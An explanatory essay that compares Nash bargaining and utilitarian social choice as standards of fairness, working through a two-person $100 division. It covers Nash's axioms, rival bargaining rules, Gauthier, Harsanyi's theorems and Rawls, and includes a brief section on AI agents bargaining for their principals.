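# Nash bargaining or social choice: which is the better standard of fairness?

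## Bargaining and aggregation applied to one division

Bargaining and social choice are two ways of settling a conflict between people. In bargaining, the parties look for terms that all of them will accept, and each party's share depends partly on what it would have if the talks failed. In social choice, a rule such as a majority vote or a formula for total welfare aggregates everyone's preferences into one decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the study of such rules to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who defended rival voting systems in eighteenth-century France, and to the economist Kenneth Arrow in the twentieth century. The modern theory of bargaining starts from *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), by the mathematician John Nash. Each tradition offers a standard for a fair settlement, and the two can give quite different results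 in a very simple case.

### Two people and $100

A and B can share $100 if they agree on how to divide it. Each wants as much money as possible, and neither cares what the other receives.

Both theories use utility, a number representing how much a person prefers an outcome. Suppose that for both A and B, utility equals the square root of the dollars received. Then $100 has a utility of 10, $25 has a utility of 5, and nothing has a utility of 0, so an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. The square root also describes their attitude to risk, because Nash used the concept of utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived from people's choices between gambles. In their theory, the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. A coin toss between $100 and nothing therefore has a utility of 5 for A, who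 would be equally content with a sure $25.

These utility numbers are partly arbitrary because a person's choices don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Twice the square root plus three would describe A's preferences as well as the square root itself.

Each possible division gives a pair of utilities, one for A and one for B. The feasible set contains all the pairs that the two could reach together. Here it is a quarter of a disc with radius 10, because each party's utility squared equals the money that party receives, and the two amounts cannot add up to more than $100. Points inside the disc represent outcomes that waste some of the money, or gambles between divisions. Points on the arc are Pareto efficient, which means that no change could benefit one party without harming the other. Many divisions are efficient,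 including an even split and one that gives A the whole $100. The two traditions disagree about which point on the arc to choose.

### The Nash solution

A party's fallback, also called the disagreement point, is what that party gets if there is no agreement. The Nash solution is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the parties' utility gains over their fallbacks. Nash derived this formula from a few axioms, which are conditions that a settlement between rational people should meet.

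In the first case, both fallbacks are $0. If A receives x dollars, the product is √x · √(100 − x), which is largest when x is 50. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, works through the same case in another setting, where the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff rate between 0 and 1. Both have square-root utility, and the Nash solution sets the rate at one half. The solution treats the two sides identically because their positions are identical.

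Now change one fact. If the talks fail, A can keep $36, while B still gets nothing. A's fallback now has a utility of 6, and the product to maximise becomes

(√x − 6) · √(100 − x).

Setting the derivative to zero and writing s for √x gives s² − 3s − 50 = 0. The positive root is about 8.73, so A gets x = s², or about $76.20, and B gets about $23.80. B's share has fallen by more than half, even though the amount to divide, B's preferences and B's fallback are unchanged.

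Moving a dollar from B to A raises the product whenever it increases A's gain by a larger percentage than it reduces B's. At an even split, A is only 1.07 units of utility better off than with no deal, so another dollar increases A's gain by about 6.6 percent. B is 7.07 units better off, so losing a dollar reduces B's gain by about 1 percent. The product keeps rising as dollars move to A until the two percentages are equal, at about 2.1 percent, when A has $76.2. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* describes the Nash solution more generally as equalising the ratio of marginal utility to total gain across the parties.

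Some of A's advantage comes from the shape of the utility function. Nash showed that when utility is proportional to money, both bargainers make the same money profit. A would then get the $36 plus half of the remaining $64, or $68, and B would get $32. Square-root utility adds $8 to A's share because B has more to fear from a breakdown. B has nothing to fall back on and values the first few dollars highly, while A already has $36 secured.

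### Adding up utilities

A vote would be of little help to A and B, who would vote against each other on every proposal to move money between them. A social welfare function is a formula that ranks outcomes for a group from its members' utilities or rankings. The best-known one, the utilitarian function, ranks outcomes by the sum of utilities. For the $100, the sum is √x + √(100 − x), which is largest at an even split. This remains true when A's fallback rises to $36, because the formula does not include the fallback.

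The table shows what each rule measures when A can keep $36 without a deal.

| Division (A / B) | A's utility gain | B's utility gain | Product of gains | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 / $50 | 1.07 | 7.07 | 7.57 | 14.14 |
| $60 / $40 | 1.75 | 6.32 | 11.04 | 14.07 |
| $68 / $32 | 2.25 | 5.66 | 12.71 | 13.90 |
| $76.2 / $23.8 | 2.73 | 4.88 | 13.31 | 13.61 |
| $85 / $15 | 3.22 | 3.87 | 12.47 | 13.09 |

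Total utility changes slowly near its peak. Going from an even split to $68 for A reduces it by less than 2 percent, so the utilitarian standard favors equality only mildly in this example.

Adding A's utility to B's also makes sense only if a unit of one is worth the same as a unit of the other. This requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement about how one person's gain or level of well-being compares with another's. Suppose someone doubles all of A's utility numbers. The new numbers represent A's choices just as well, but the sum is now largest when A gets $80 and B gets $20. The Nash solution does not need the comparison and stays the same, because doubling A's utilities doubles the product at every division. A utilitarian who recommends $50 each therefore needs a reason, beyond the choices A and B make, for measuring both people on the same scale.

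As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, adding utilities requires units that are comparable between people, so that one person's gain can offset another's loss. The maximin rule, which ranks outcomes by the position of the worst-off person, requires comparable levels instead. If A and B have identical square-root utilities on a common scale, maximin also gives them $50 each.

The two approaches also differ in practice, because any bargainer can bring about the fallback by refusing to agree, whereas a welfare function includes no such veto. If A could keep $64 without a deal, the sum would still be largest at $50 each, and A would do better to refuse the deal. Kıbrıs mentions a remedy, which is to maximise the sum only over outcomes that nobody would reject. A would then receive exactly $64, and B would take the entire benefit of the agreement.

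### What A's agreement establishes

With a fallback of $36, however, A has no reason to reject an even split, because $50 is $14 more than A would get without a deal. Any division that gives A more than $36 but less than $100 leaves both A and B better off than no deal.

So A's willingness to take part does not by itself justify the $76.2 that the Nash solution gives A, because A would also take part for $50 or $37. The fallback explains why A would refuse $30, but the exact amount needs a further argument. One could argue that two equally able bargainers would in fact agree on that amount, which is a claim about behaviour. One could also make the moral claim that a person with a better fallback is entitled to a larger share of what the two produce together. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other.

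### Prediction, fairness and legitimacy

Predicting a bargain and judging it fair are easy to confuse, and Nash does so in his own paper. He defines a solution as the amount of satisfaction each person "should expect to get", and a few pages later describes the same point as representing the agreements the two people might accept "as fair bargains". Kıbrıs separates these readings. A bargaining rule can be read positively, as a description of what negotiators will do, and judged by how well it matches real negotiations. It can also be read normatively, as guidance on what they should accept, much like an arbitrator's.

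As a prediction, $76.2 depends on Nash's strong idealising assumptions that both people are highly rational, have equal bargaining skill and know each other's preferences fully. If A were a timid negotiator and settled for $60, the prediction would be wrong, but that would not settle whether $60 was fair.

Calling $76.2 fair requires a moral defence, which may depend on facts that the calculation leaves out, such as whether A saved the $36, inherited it or cheated someone out of it. An essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking describes two travellers on a Greek island. One finds a $100 note, but only the other has the passport needed to change it into euros. If their utility functions are the same, the Nash solution is an even split, but both may well think that the finder deserves more. Adding up utilities would not help the finder either. The essay also borrows a harsher case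 from the economist Amartya Sen, in which workers accept very low wages because their only alternative is starvation, but their acceptance does not make the wages fair.

A further issue is legitimacy, or whether a settlement is binding on the people it affects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the word has a descriptive use and a normative one. The descriptive use, which the sociologist Max Weber made influential, refers to people's belief that an authority has a claim on them. The normative use refers to authority or power that really is justified. The normative use is the relevant one here, since A and B might both mistakenly believe that an award binds them.

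Philosophers disagree about how closely legitimacy is tied to justice. John Rawls held that legitimacy demands less than justice, so institutions can be legitimate and still unjust. Philip Pettit holds that either can exist without the other, because justice concerns the social order a state imposes and legitimacy concerns how the state imposes it. The $100 can illustrate Pettit's view. Suppose A and B promise in advance to accept an arbitrator's award, and the arbitrator, after an honest hearing, misjudges the case and gives A $60 when $50 would have been fair. B may still have to honour the promise. Now suppose instead that a stranger takes the money and hands A and B $50 each. The division may be fair, but the stranger had no right to impose it.

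### Personal AI agents

The choice between bargaining and aggregation may not matter much when two people divide one sum of money. It matters more if AI agents make bargaining practical for conflicts that societies now settle by law or regulation. *The Coasean Singularity?* considers AI agents that search, negotiate and transact for the people they represent, called their principals. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, imagines agents as "faithful representatives" that keep adjusting to their principals' preferences and negotiate for them at little cost.

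Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, considers what this could mean for public rules in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. The essay builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict by a private deal if bargaining were cheap and easy. It usually isn't, because thousands of residents cannot find every driver who passes their homes, agree on a price and collect the money, so governments impose a common rule instead. Krier suggests that personal agents could do this instantly. The agent of a family whose child has asthma might ask any diesel truck entering the street for a fee, and the truck's agent would pay it or choose another route. A developer might pay the homeowners near a new building instead of lobbying the planning authority. Krier would keep equal votes for some matters, including the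 character of a neighbourhood, although the example of the new building relies on prices.

A ban on diesel trucks applies equally to every household on the street, but what a household gets from a bargain depends on where it starts, as Krier accepts. Someone has to decide whether people begin with a right to make noise or a right to quiet. The agents can bargain in either case, but the decision affects who ends up richer, and Krier treats it as a collective choice that belongs to democratic politics. Like A's $36, such a right determines what one side can keep if the other refuses to pay, and the agents cannot begin to bargain until it has been assigned.

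## The case for bargained terms

A defender of bargained terms has to explain why one division is fairer than any other that A and B would both accept. The best-known explanation treats the division as an arbitrator's award. It starts from conditions that any fair award should meet and shows that only one division meets them all.

### Nash's axioms as demands on an arbitrator

Nash stated the conditions as assumptions about what two rational people would agree on, but in the normative interpretation that Kıbrıs describes, they are requirements that an arbitrator's decision must meet. Suppose A and B take the $100 to an arbitrator who knows nothing about them except their utility functions and fallbacks.

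The first axiom is that the award must be Pareto efficient. An award of $45 each would fail because it wastes $10 that A and B could have shared.

The symmetry axiom requires the parties to gain equally when their positions are interchangeable, meaning that swapping their utilities leaves the feasible set and the fallbacks unchanged. A and B are in this position when both fallbacks are $0, since the arbitrator knows no fact that could justify favouring either. If A's fallback is $36 instead, their positions differ and the axiom no longer applies directly.

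Independence of the utility scale means the award must stay the same when the zero or unit of a person's utility numbers changes. Otherwise a person could get a better award just by reporting larger numbers. Nash did not list this as a separate axiom because the zero and unit are already arbitrary in his theory. Critics reply that this requirement also stops the arbitrator from considering who needs the money more.

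The last axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that the award stay the same if some options are removed but the award itself is still possible. Suppose the arbitrator gives A $76.2 and then learns of a rule that nobody may receive more than $80. The award complies with the rule, so it stands. Nash argues that two people who consider a bargain fair among many possibilities should also be willing to rule out some of the others in advance. The axiom also prevents a party from shifting the award by making extreme proposals that have no chance of success. Kıbrıs prefers the name "contraction independence", because economists disagree about whether the missing options are irrelevant.

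### Why only one rule satisfies the axioms

Nash proved that maximising the product of the parties' gains is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. The proof is short enough to follow using the $100 example, with A's fallback at $36.

1. Find the division with the largest product. It gives A $76.2 and B $23.8, which are utility gains of about 2.73 and 4.88.
2. Change the scales. Set each person's zero at the fallback, and use the gains from step 1 as the new units. The chosen division now gives each person a utility of exactly 1, and the product is also 1. Scale independence guarantees that this relabelling does not affect the award.
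3. Show that no feasible outcome has new utilities adding up to more than 2. If one did, A and B could agree on a gamble with a small chance of that outcome and a large chance of the division from step 1. The product for this gamble would be more than 1, but step 1 has already found the largest product.
4. Enlarge the feasible set to a square that treats A and B identically and has one side along the line where their utilities add up to 2. The square contains outcomes that the two could never reach. At one of them A gains 2 and B gains nothing, which would take about $131. In this imaginary problem, symmetry requires equal gains and efficiency requires a point on the line, so the award must be 1 for each.
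5. Remove the imaginary outcomes. The award of 1 each is still possible, so the independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the arbitrator to keep it. In dollars, this is $76.2 for A and $23.8 for B.

The proof uses a larger, imaginary problem to apply symmetry to people in different positions, although the axiom seemed to cover only people in identical ones. This extension depends on steps 2 and 5. Anyone who thinks $76.2 is too much for A therefore has to reject one of the axioms, most plausibly scale independence or the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This is the argument's main strength, because each axiom looks modest and none is about rewarding people for good fallbacks.

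Not every defender of the Nash solution accepts it as a standard for arbitrators. The economist Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, holds that ethical decisions require comparisons between people's utilities, which Nash's axioms exclude. Binmore uses the solution only to predict what self-interested bargainers would do.

### Two rival rules

The independence of irrelevant alternatives has an awkward consequence. Suppose A and B are choosing a joint project, and each measures utility as the gain over what they would get without an agreement. One project gives A 100 and B nothing, another does the reverse, and a third gives each of them 75. They can also draw lots between projects. The Nash solution is the third project.

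Now a fourth project becomes possible, which gives A 100 and B 70. Whatever gain A insists on, B can now get at least as much as before, and often more. But the product of the gains is 7,000 for the new project and 5,625 for the third, so the Nash solution moves to the new project, and B's gain falls from 75 to 70 because B's opportunities improved.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept efficiency, symmetry and scale independence, replaced the independence of irrelevant alternatives with a monotonicity axiom, and proved that these four axioms also lead to a unique solution. The monotonicity axiom requires that if the feasible set expands and one person's best possible gain stays the same, the other person should not lose. Their solution gives each person the same fraction of the largest gain that person could have had. In the project example,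 A and B would draw lots between projects so that each expects a gain of about 77.

In the $100 example, A's largest possible gain is 4 units of utility, from 6 to 10, if A takes all the money. B's is 8 units, because A would walk away if B got more than $64. The largest equal fraction of these gains that both can get at once is about 64 percent, which gives A about $73.50 and B about $26.50.

This rule treats the $80 limit differently. A can no longer get the full $100, so A's largest possible gain shrinks and A's award drops to about $66.2. The choice between the two rules depends largely on whether A should get less because A has lost something, or a limit above the original award should have no effect on it.

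Another alternative, which Kıbrıs calls the Egalitarian rule, gives both parties the same gain in utility. It satisfies a very strong form of monotonicity, because no party ever loses when the feasible set expands. In the $100 example, however, it gives A $88.4 and B only $11.6.

| Rule | Division (A / B) | Utility gains (A / B) | Share of largest possible gain (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | $88.4 / $11.6 | 3.40 / 3.40 | 85% / 43% |
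| Nash | $76.2 / $23.8 | 2.73 / 4.88 | 68% / 61% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | $73.5 / $26.5 | 2.57 / 5.15 | 64% / 64% |
| Even split | $50 / $50 | 1.07 / 7.07 | 27% / 88% |

The equal-gains rule favours A because A already has $36 secured and extra dollars add little to A's utility. A needs $52.4 on top of the fallback to gain as much utility as B gains from $11.6. Because the rule gives both people the same gain in utility, the gap between their utilities stays at 6 units, as it was before they agreed. Under the Nash solution the gap shrinks to about 3.8. Anyone who wants bargaining to reduce inequality should therefore check what a rule equalises rather than rely on its name.

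The equal-gains rule also violates scale independence. Doubling A's utility numbers lowers A's equal-gains award from $88.4 to $73.5 but does not change the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky awards. All three rules give each side $50 when both fallbacks are $0, so they differ only in how much they award for a better fallback.

### Patience as a source of bargaining power

An arbitrator has good reason to give both parties equal weight, but real bargainers may differ in more than their fallbacks. Kıbrıs describes a family of rules that satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry. They maximise a weighted product, which in the $100 example is

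(√x − 6)^p · (√(100 − x))^(1 − p).

The exponent p is A's bargaining weight, and 1 − p is B's. With equal weights, A gets $76.2 as before. A gets about $85.1 with twice B's weight and about $65.8 with half B's weight. As p rises from 0 to 1, A's share takes every value from $36 to $100. The other axioms alone therefore do not determine how much A should get, and calling $76.2 fair requires a reason to weight A and B equally.

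For a prediction, the weights have to come from facts about the bargainers. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a procedure that lets us calculate them. Two people take turns proposing how to divide a sum until one accepts the other's proposal. Delay makes the money worth less to them. With a discount factor of 0.95, a dollar in the next round is worth 95 cents now. Suppose that the first player has this discount factor and the second, who is less patient, has a factor of 0.90. Suppose also, for simplicity, that utility is proportional to money and that both get nothing without a deal.

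Let x be the share that the first player keeps when making an offer, and let y be the share that the second player keeps when making one. The first player only has to offer the second what waiting would be worth, so 1 − x = δ₂y, where δ₂ is the second player's discount factor. The same reasoning applies when the second player makes the offer, so 1 − y = δ₁x. Solving the two equations gives

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂),

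which is 0.10 / 0.145, or about 0.69.

The first player therefore offers $31 out of $100, and the second accepts at once. If the second player refused, they could keep about $34.5 in the next round, but that is worth only $31 today. The second player might threaten to refuse anything below $50, but carrying it out would be costly, so the first player has no reason to believe the threat. Rubinstein's solution allows only threats that a player would want to carry out.

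Some of the $69 comes from going first. If the less patient player made the opening offer, the more patient one would get about $65.5. This advantage shrinks as the players make offers more quickly, and in the limit the more patient player gets about $67 whoever starts. Binmore shows that the limit is a weighted Nash solution, in which each player's weight is inversely proportional to the rate at which that player discounts the future. Both players in the model bargain perfectly, so the weights measure patience, not skill. If the two are equally patient, the weights are equal and the result is the ordinary, symmetric Nash solution.

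*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) also considers people who settle because they fear the talks will collapse. Suppose each refusal by A or B has a 10 percent chance of ending the talks, which would leave A with $36 and B with nothing. A gets about $78.7 by making the first offer and $73.7 if B makes it. With a 1 percent chance, the figures are $76.4 and $75.9. As the chance falls toward zero, both figures approach $76.2, the arbitrator's award under Nash's axioms.

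This agreement between the two methods strengthens the case for bargained terms. An arbitrator who follows the axioms would impose roughly what two equally patient people would agree on themselves, so neither would have much to gain by avoiding arbitration. But the result depends on the procedure. Binmore describes a game, designed by Hervé Moulin, that leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead. The players first bid probabilities for the right to make a proposal, and a referee then runs a lottery using the winning bid. These rules need far more organisation than alternating offers, and Binmore considers them unnatural because nothing explains who appointed the referee or why the players obey.

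The models also don't settle whether impatient people should receive less, and it is not obvious that they should if they are impatient because the rent is due.

### Justice as mutual advantage

In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher Gauthier (1986) turned rational bargaining into a theory of justice. When people each pursue their own interests directly, they often all end up worse off than they could have been by cooperating. Gauthier therefore proposed to understand morality as the terms of a bargain among all rational people, each of whom accepts limits in exchange for the benefits of cooperation.

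The bargain begins from an initial position, which for Gauthier must exclude advantages gained by making others worse off. Each person claims as much of the benefit as possible, and then everyone makes concessions until their claims are compatible. The size of a concession is measured as a proportion:

relative concession = (claim − outcome) / (claim − initial position).

All three quantities are utilities. Gauthier's principle, minimax relative concession, is to choose the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible.

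Suppose that A came by the $36 fairly, so it counts as A's initial position. A claims the whole $100, and B claims $64. Under an even split, A would concede 73 percent of the possible gain and B only 12 percent. Under the Nash solution, A concedes 32 percent and B 39 percent. Gauthier's principle makes the largest concession as small as possible, so both concede about 36 percent and A gets $73.50. Binmore notes that with two people, this principle gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

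Gauthier argues that every bargainer wants to concede as little as possible, so nobody can expect a rational person to make a concession that they would not make themselves. Stated in terms of benefits, his principle is that the person who receives the smallest proportion of their possible gain should receive as large a proportion as they can. On his account, the principle expresses impartiality, and rational bargaining leads to a just division.

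Binmore accepts that equally rational people would make the same concessions in equivalent circumstances. But Gauthier counts two concessions as equivalent whenever they are the same percentage of the possible gain, and Binmore finds no reason for this in Gauthier's book. Another weak point is that the players' claims determine the outcome, even though each rational player already knows what the other will claim and so learns nothing from the announcement.

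Gauthier later kept his rule but gave up the claim that self-interested bargaining produces it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, his 2013 article bases morality on rational cooperators who refuse to leave benefits unused and who maximise the smallest proportionate gain, rather than on a bargaining problem between people who maximise their own utility. The rule still gives A $73.5, but the change is a significant problem for anyone who wants to defend the rule as the result of a bargain.

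### Why people would keep to the terms

People who agree to a just division also need a reason to keep to it. Thomas Hobbes's character the Foole accepts that agreements are useful but sees no reason to keep one when he would gain more by breaking it. Gauthier answers by comparing two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever benefits them most at the time. A constrained maximizer keeps to fair and efficient terms, but only with people who can be expected to do the same.

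Suppose two people can each do a job for the other that costs the worker $10 and is worth $30 to the recipient. If both work, each gains $20. If only one works, that person loses $10 and the other gains $30. Also suppose that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and both work 80 percent of the time, and that a straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one into working for nothing 20 percent of the time. Otherwise, nobody works.

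If half the population are constrained maximizers, each gains $7 on average from meeting a stranger, while a straightforward maximizer gains $3. Constraint is more profitable here because it opens up more opportunities than it closes off. If only one person in ten is constrained, a constrained maximizer loses about 20 cents on average and a straightforward one gains 60 cents. Gauthier acknowledges that a significant proportion of people must be constrained maximizers and that they must be reasonably able to recognise one another.

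Bargained terms leave each person better off overall than no deal would, so they rely less on enforcement or goodwill. Maximising a welfare function can produce a division that leaves someone worse off than no deal, and that division would have to rely on enforcement or on that person's goodwill.

Mutual advantage alone does not single out $73.5. Gauthier therefore adds that the right disposition is "narrow compliance", cooperating only on terms that are at least close to fair. People who accepted any improvement, however small, would invite others to take nearly everything. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, reports a problem that Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found with this idea and proposes an amended definition of narrow compliance to resolve it.

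Binmore's objection goes further, because he questions whether anyone can adopt such a disposition at all. People would often benefit from binding themselves to future behaviour, but he denies that they can do so without a way to enforce the commitment. If he is right, an agreement has to be self-policing, with each person better off keeping it at every stage. In his example, two criminals exchanging heroin for money can hand over both gradually, so that neither ever has much to gain by running away.

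Both accounts tie justice to what people can gain from one another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this may exclude people who have little to offer, such as those with severe disabilities and the global poor, and many critics find that unacceptable.

### Consent without a judge or a common scale

Each party has a direct reason to accept the terms of a bargain, because they agreed to it and are better off as a result. The encyclopedia describes contractarians as treating individuals as the best judges of their own interests, so nobody else has to decide what would be good for each party.

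The answer is strongest when the people concerned have actually agreed. David Hume objected that our ancestors' consent does not bind us, and Ronald Dworkin that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement at all. Some contractarians reply that the imagined bargain is a way to discover what rationality requires, and that its authority never depended on anyone's actual agreement. This may rescue the theory, but it gives up the simple appeal of consent. Gauthier's $73.5 would then be fair because of an argument about concessions, even if B had refused it.

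Bargaining also reduces the need for a central judge. A judge who wants to maximise total utility or apply the Nash formula has to find out how much every person values every outcome, and people may lie. Kıbrıs shows that a party can gain under the Nash formula by appearing less afraid of risk. If B convinced the arbitrator that B's utility was proportional to money, B's award would rise from $23.8 to about $34.2. Two people who bargain directly don't have to report their utilities to anyone, but they can still bluff. Both Nash and Rubinstein assumed that each side knows the other's preferences, so their exact predictions are less reliable for strangers than for people who know each other well.

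Finally, bargainers do not need the common scale that adding up utilities requires. In an example from Nash, Bill and Jack have no money but own several small objects to trade. In the Nash solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. Multiplying all of Jack's utilities by 20 would not change this trade, but maximizing the sum of their utilities would then require giving Jack every object.

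## The case for impartial aggregation

The Nash solution gives A $26.2 more, and B $26.2 less, because A has a $36 fallback. A supporter of aggregation would ask why B should bear that loss when the fallback doesn't change how much either of them benefits from money. On this view, a fair division is one that an impartial rule picks based on everyone's preferences, regardless of what each person could get alone.

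The economist John Harsanyi gave the most developed defence of this view. He asked what a rational person would choose without knowing which position they would occupy, and he proved a theorem about social rankings that respect people's own preferences.

### The impartial observer

Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, describes a millionaire who prefers capitalism to socialism because life under capitalism is good for a millionaire. That preference may be reasonable, but nobody would call it a moral judgement. It would become one if the millionaire chose between the two systems as if equally likely to end up in any social position. The millionaire may know their real position, but must do their best to disregard it.

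If a society has n positions with utilities U₁ to Uₙ, an equal chance of occupying each has an expected utility of

(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n.

A rational observer maximises this amount, and so ranks societies by their average utility. For a fixed number of people, the average and the sum give the same ranking.

Suppose the observer has an even chance of being A or B. The Nash division of $76.2 and $23.8 then has an expected utility of about 6.80, equivalent to a sure $46.3. An even split has a utility of 7.07, equivalent to a sure $50, so the observer prefers it. Knowing that one of the two can keep $36 without a deal gives the observer no reason to favour that person, because the observer is just as likely to be the other.

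The observer must also adopt each person's tastes. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark explain in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* that an observer who imagines being A for certain must have preferences that match A's. This prevents the observer from replacing A's idea of a good life with the observer's own. But the observer also has to compare being A with being B, which requires the interpersonal comparisons that Nash avoided.

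Many people do not seem to judge a society as if it were a gamble. *To Be or not To Be Involved* (2006), a questionnaire study, compared how people rank risky payoffs with how they rank distributions of income, and reports important, systematic differences between the two across cultures. This doesn't refute Harsanyi, who was describing how a rational person should judge, but it makes it harder to say that his observer merely spells out what people already believe about fairness.

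### The aggregation theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) also gave an argument that needs no imaginary observer. It assumes that each person's ranking of gambles and the social ranking both follow expected utility. A Pareto condition links the individual rankings to the social one. If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, it must be at least as good socially, and if someone also finds it better, it must be better socially.

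From these assumptions it follows that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives an accessible proof that uses fruit. The proof also works with money. Let V(25, 36) be the social value of giving A $25 and B $36, and let V(0, 0) be zero.

Compare two ways of tossing a coin. In a joint toss, heads gives A $25 and B $36, and tails gives both of them nothing. In a separate toss, heads gives A $25 and B nothing, and tails gives B $36 and A nothing. In either toss, A has an even chance of $25 and B has an even chance of $36, so neither of them minds which one takes place. The Pareto condition therefore makes the two tosses equally good socially. Since the social ranking follows expected utility, the value of each toss is the average of its two results:

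½V(25, 36) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(25, 0) + ½V(0, 36).

This means V(25, 36) = V(25, 0) + V(0, 36), so the value of what A gets and the value of what B gets add up.

With square-root utility, a sure $25 is worth the same to A as an even chance of $100. If B gets nothing either way, the Pareto condition makes these equally good socially, so V(25, 0) is half of V(100, 0). Similarly, $36 is worth the same to B as a 60 percent chance of $100. Putting these together gives

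V(25, 36) = 0.5 · V(100, 0) + 0.6 · V(0, 100).

The numbers 0.5 and 0.6 are A's and B's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, and V(100, 0) and V(0, 100) are the weights. The same steps work for any other pair of amounts, as long as A's and B's outcomes can occur in any combination.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, which makes two outcomes equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. If A and B have the same square-root utility on a common scale, their weights must then be equal, and the best division is $50 each.

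The Nash award of $76.2 also maximises a weighted sum of utilities in which A's utility counts about 1.79 times as much as B's. Without A's fallback, the weights would be equal. An arbitrator who follows Nash therefore gives A's utility more weight because A has $36 to fall back on. The principle of impartiality gives someone who wants equal weights a clear reason to reject this, but the theorem alone does not, because it allows any positive weights.

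The theorem also counts against rules that judge only final results. Suppose A and B can either take $16 each from a pot of $100 and waste the rest, or toss a coin for the whole pot. For each of them, the sure $16 has a utility of 4 and the toss has an expected utility of 5, so both want to toss. A judge who applies maximin to the final result would choose $16 each, because the toss always leaves one of them with nothing, and would therefore impose an option that both consider worse.

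Some philosophers accept this consequence. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject a Pareto condition for gambles. They can reply that although A and B both like their chances, one of them is certain to end up poor.

Other critics, beginning with the economist Peter Diamond, object to the requirement that the social ranking follow expected utility theory. Suppose A and B both want a ticket that they cannot share and that would benefit them equally. An equally weighted sum of their utilities ranks giving it to A, giving it to B and tossing a coin as equally good. Most people would say the coin toss is fairer. A defender of the sum can count B's resentment at being passed over as a loss of utility, but this works only if B resents it, and the toss seems fairer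 even if B never finds out.

### The Sen–Weymark objection

Classical utilitarians wanted to add up well-being, but the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem represent preferences between gambles. Amartya Sen argued that these utilities need not also measure well-being. He wrote that the theorem gives "only linearity" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015, *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*). The economist John Weymark later formalized the objection.

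Suppose that A's and B's well-being is proportional to their money, and that their utility is the square root of their money only because they dislike risk. Every division of the $100 then produces the same total well-being, so a utilitarian would have no preference between $50 each and $100 for A. The sum of their utilities is still highest at $50 each. Harsanyi's formula is now a sum of square roots of well-being, which gives more weight to a gain when it goes to someone badly off. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism, a rival to utilitarianism.

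Greaves replies that the objection is mostly about words. Whether one cube is twice as big as another depends on whether "big" refers to side length, face area or volume. Greaves argues that before decision theory, "well-being" was probably indeterminate in a similar way. If so, Harsanyi was free to make it precise by measuring it through choices between gambles, and the theorem supports utilitarianism when well-being is measured this way.

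Fleurbaey and Mongin try to answer Sen on his own terms. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total well-being, and assume that this ranking can be extended to gambles while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. They then prove that the well-being numbers must also be utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. The result depends heavily on that assumption, however. If well-being is proportional to money but utility is the square root of money, no such extension exists, because no weighted sum of the utilities ranks all divisions of the $100 equally, as total well-being does.

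Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point but still think the theorem is important, because it connects attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. Under Harsanyi's assumptions, the theorem leads to utilitarianism if it is best for each person to be neutral about risks to their own well-being, and to extra weight for the worse off if it is best for each person to be cautious.

Neither reply justifies equal weights. Greaves agrees with Fleurbaey and Mongin that Harsanyi's theorem establishes at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. For the choice between $76.2 and $50, the lack of a justification for equal weights matters more than the dispute over what to call the sum.

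### Rawls and the worst-off

John Rawls also asked what people would choose without knowing their own position, but he reached a different answer. In his original position, people choose principles for their society's basic institutions from behind a veil of ignorance, which hides their social position, talents and particular interests. Unlike Harsanyi's observer, who has an equal chance of being anyone, they have no probabilities to calculate with.

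Fleurbaey and colleagues summarise the principles that Rawls thought people behind the veil of ignorance would choose. Equal liberties come first, then fair equality of opportunity, and only then the requirement that institutions make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Rawls measured how well off people are not by their utility but by their primary goods, which include rights, opportunities, income, wealth and self-respect. He thought that an observer who maximises average utility would be gambling with society's most basic institutions.

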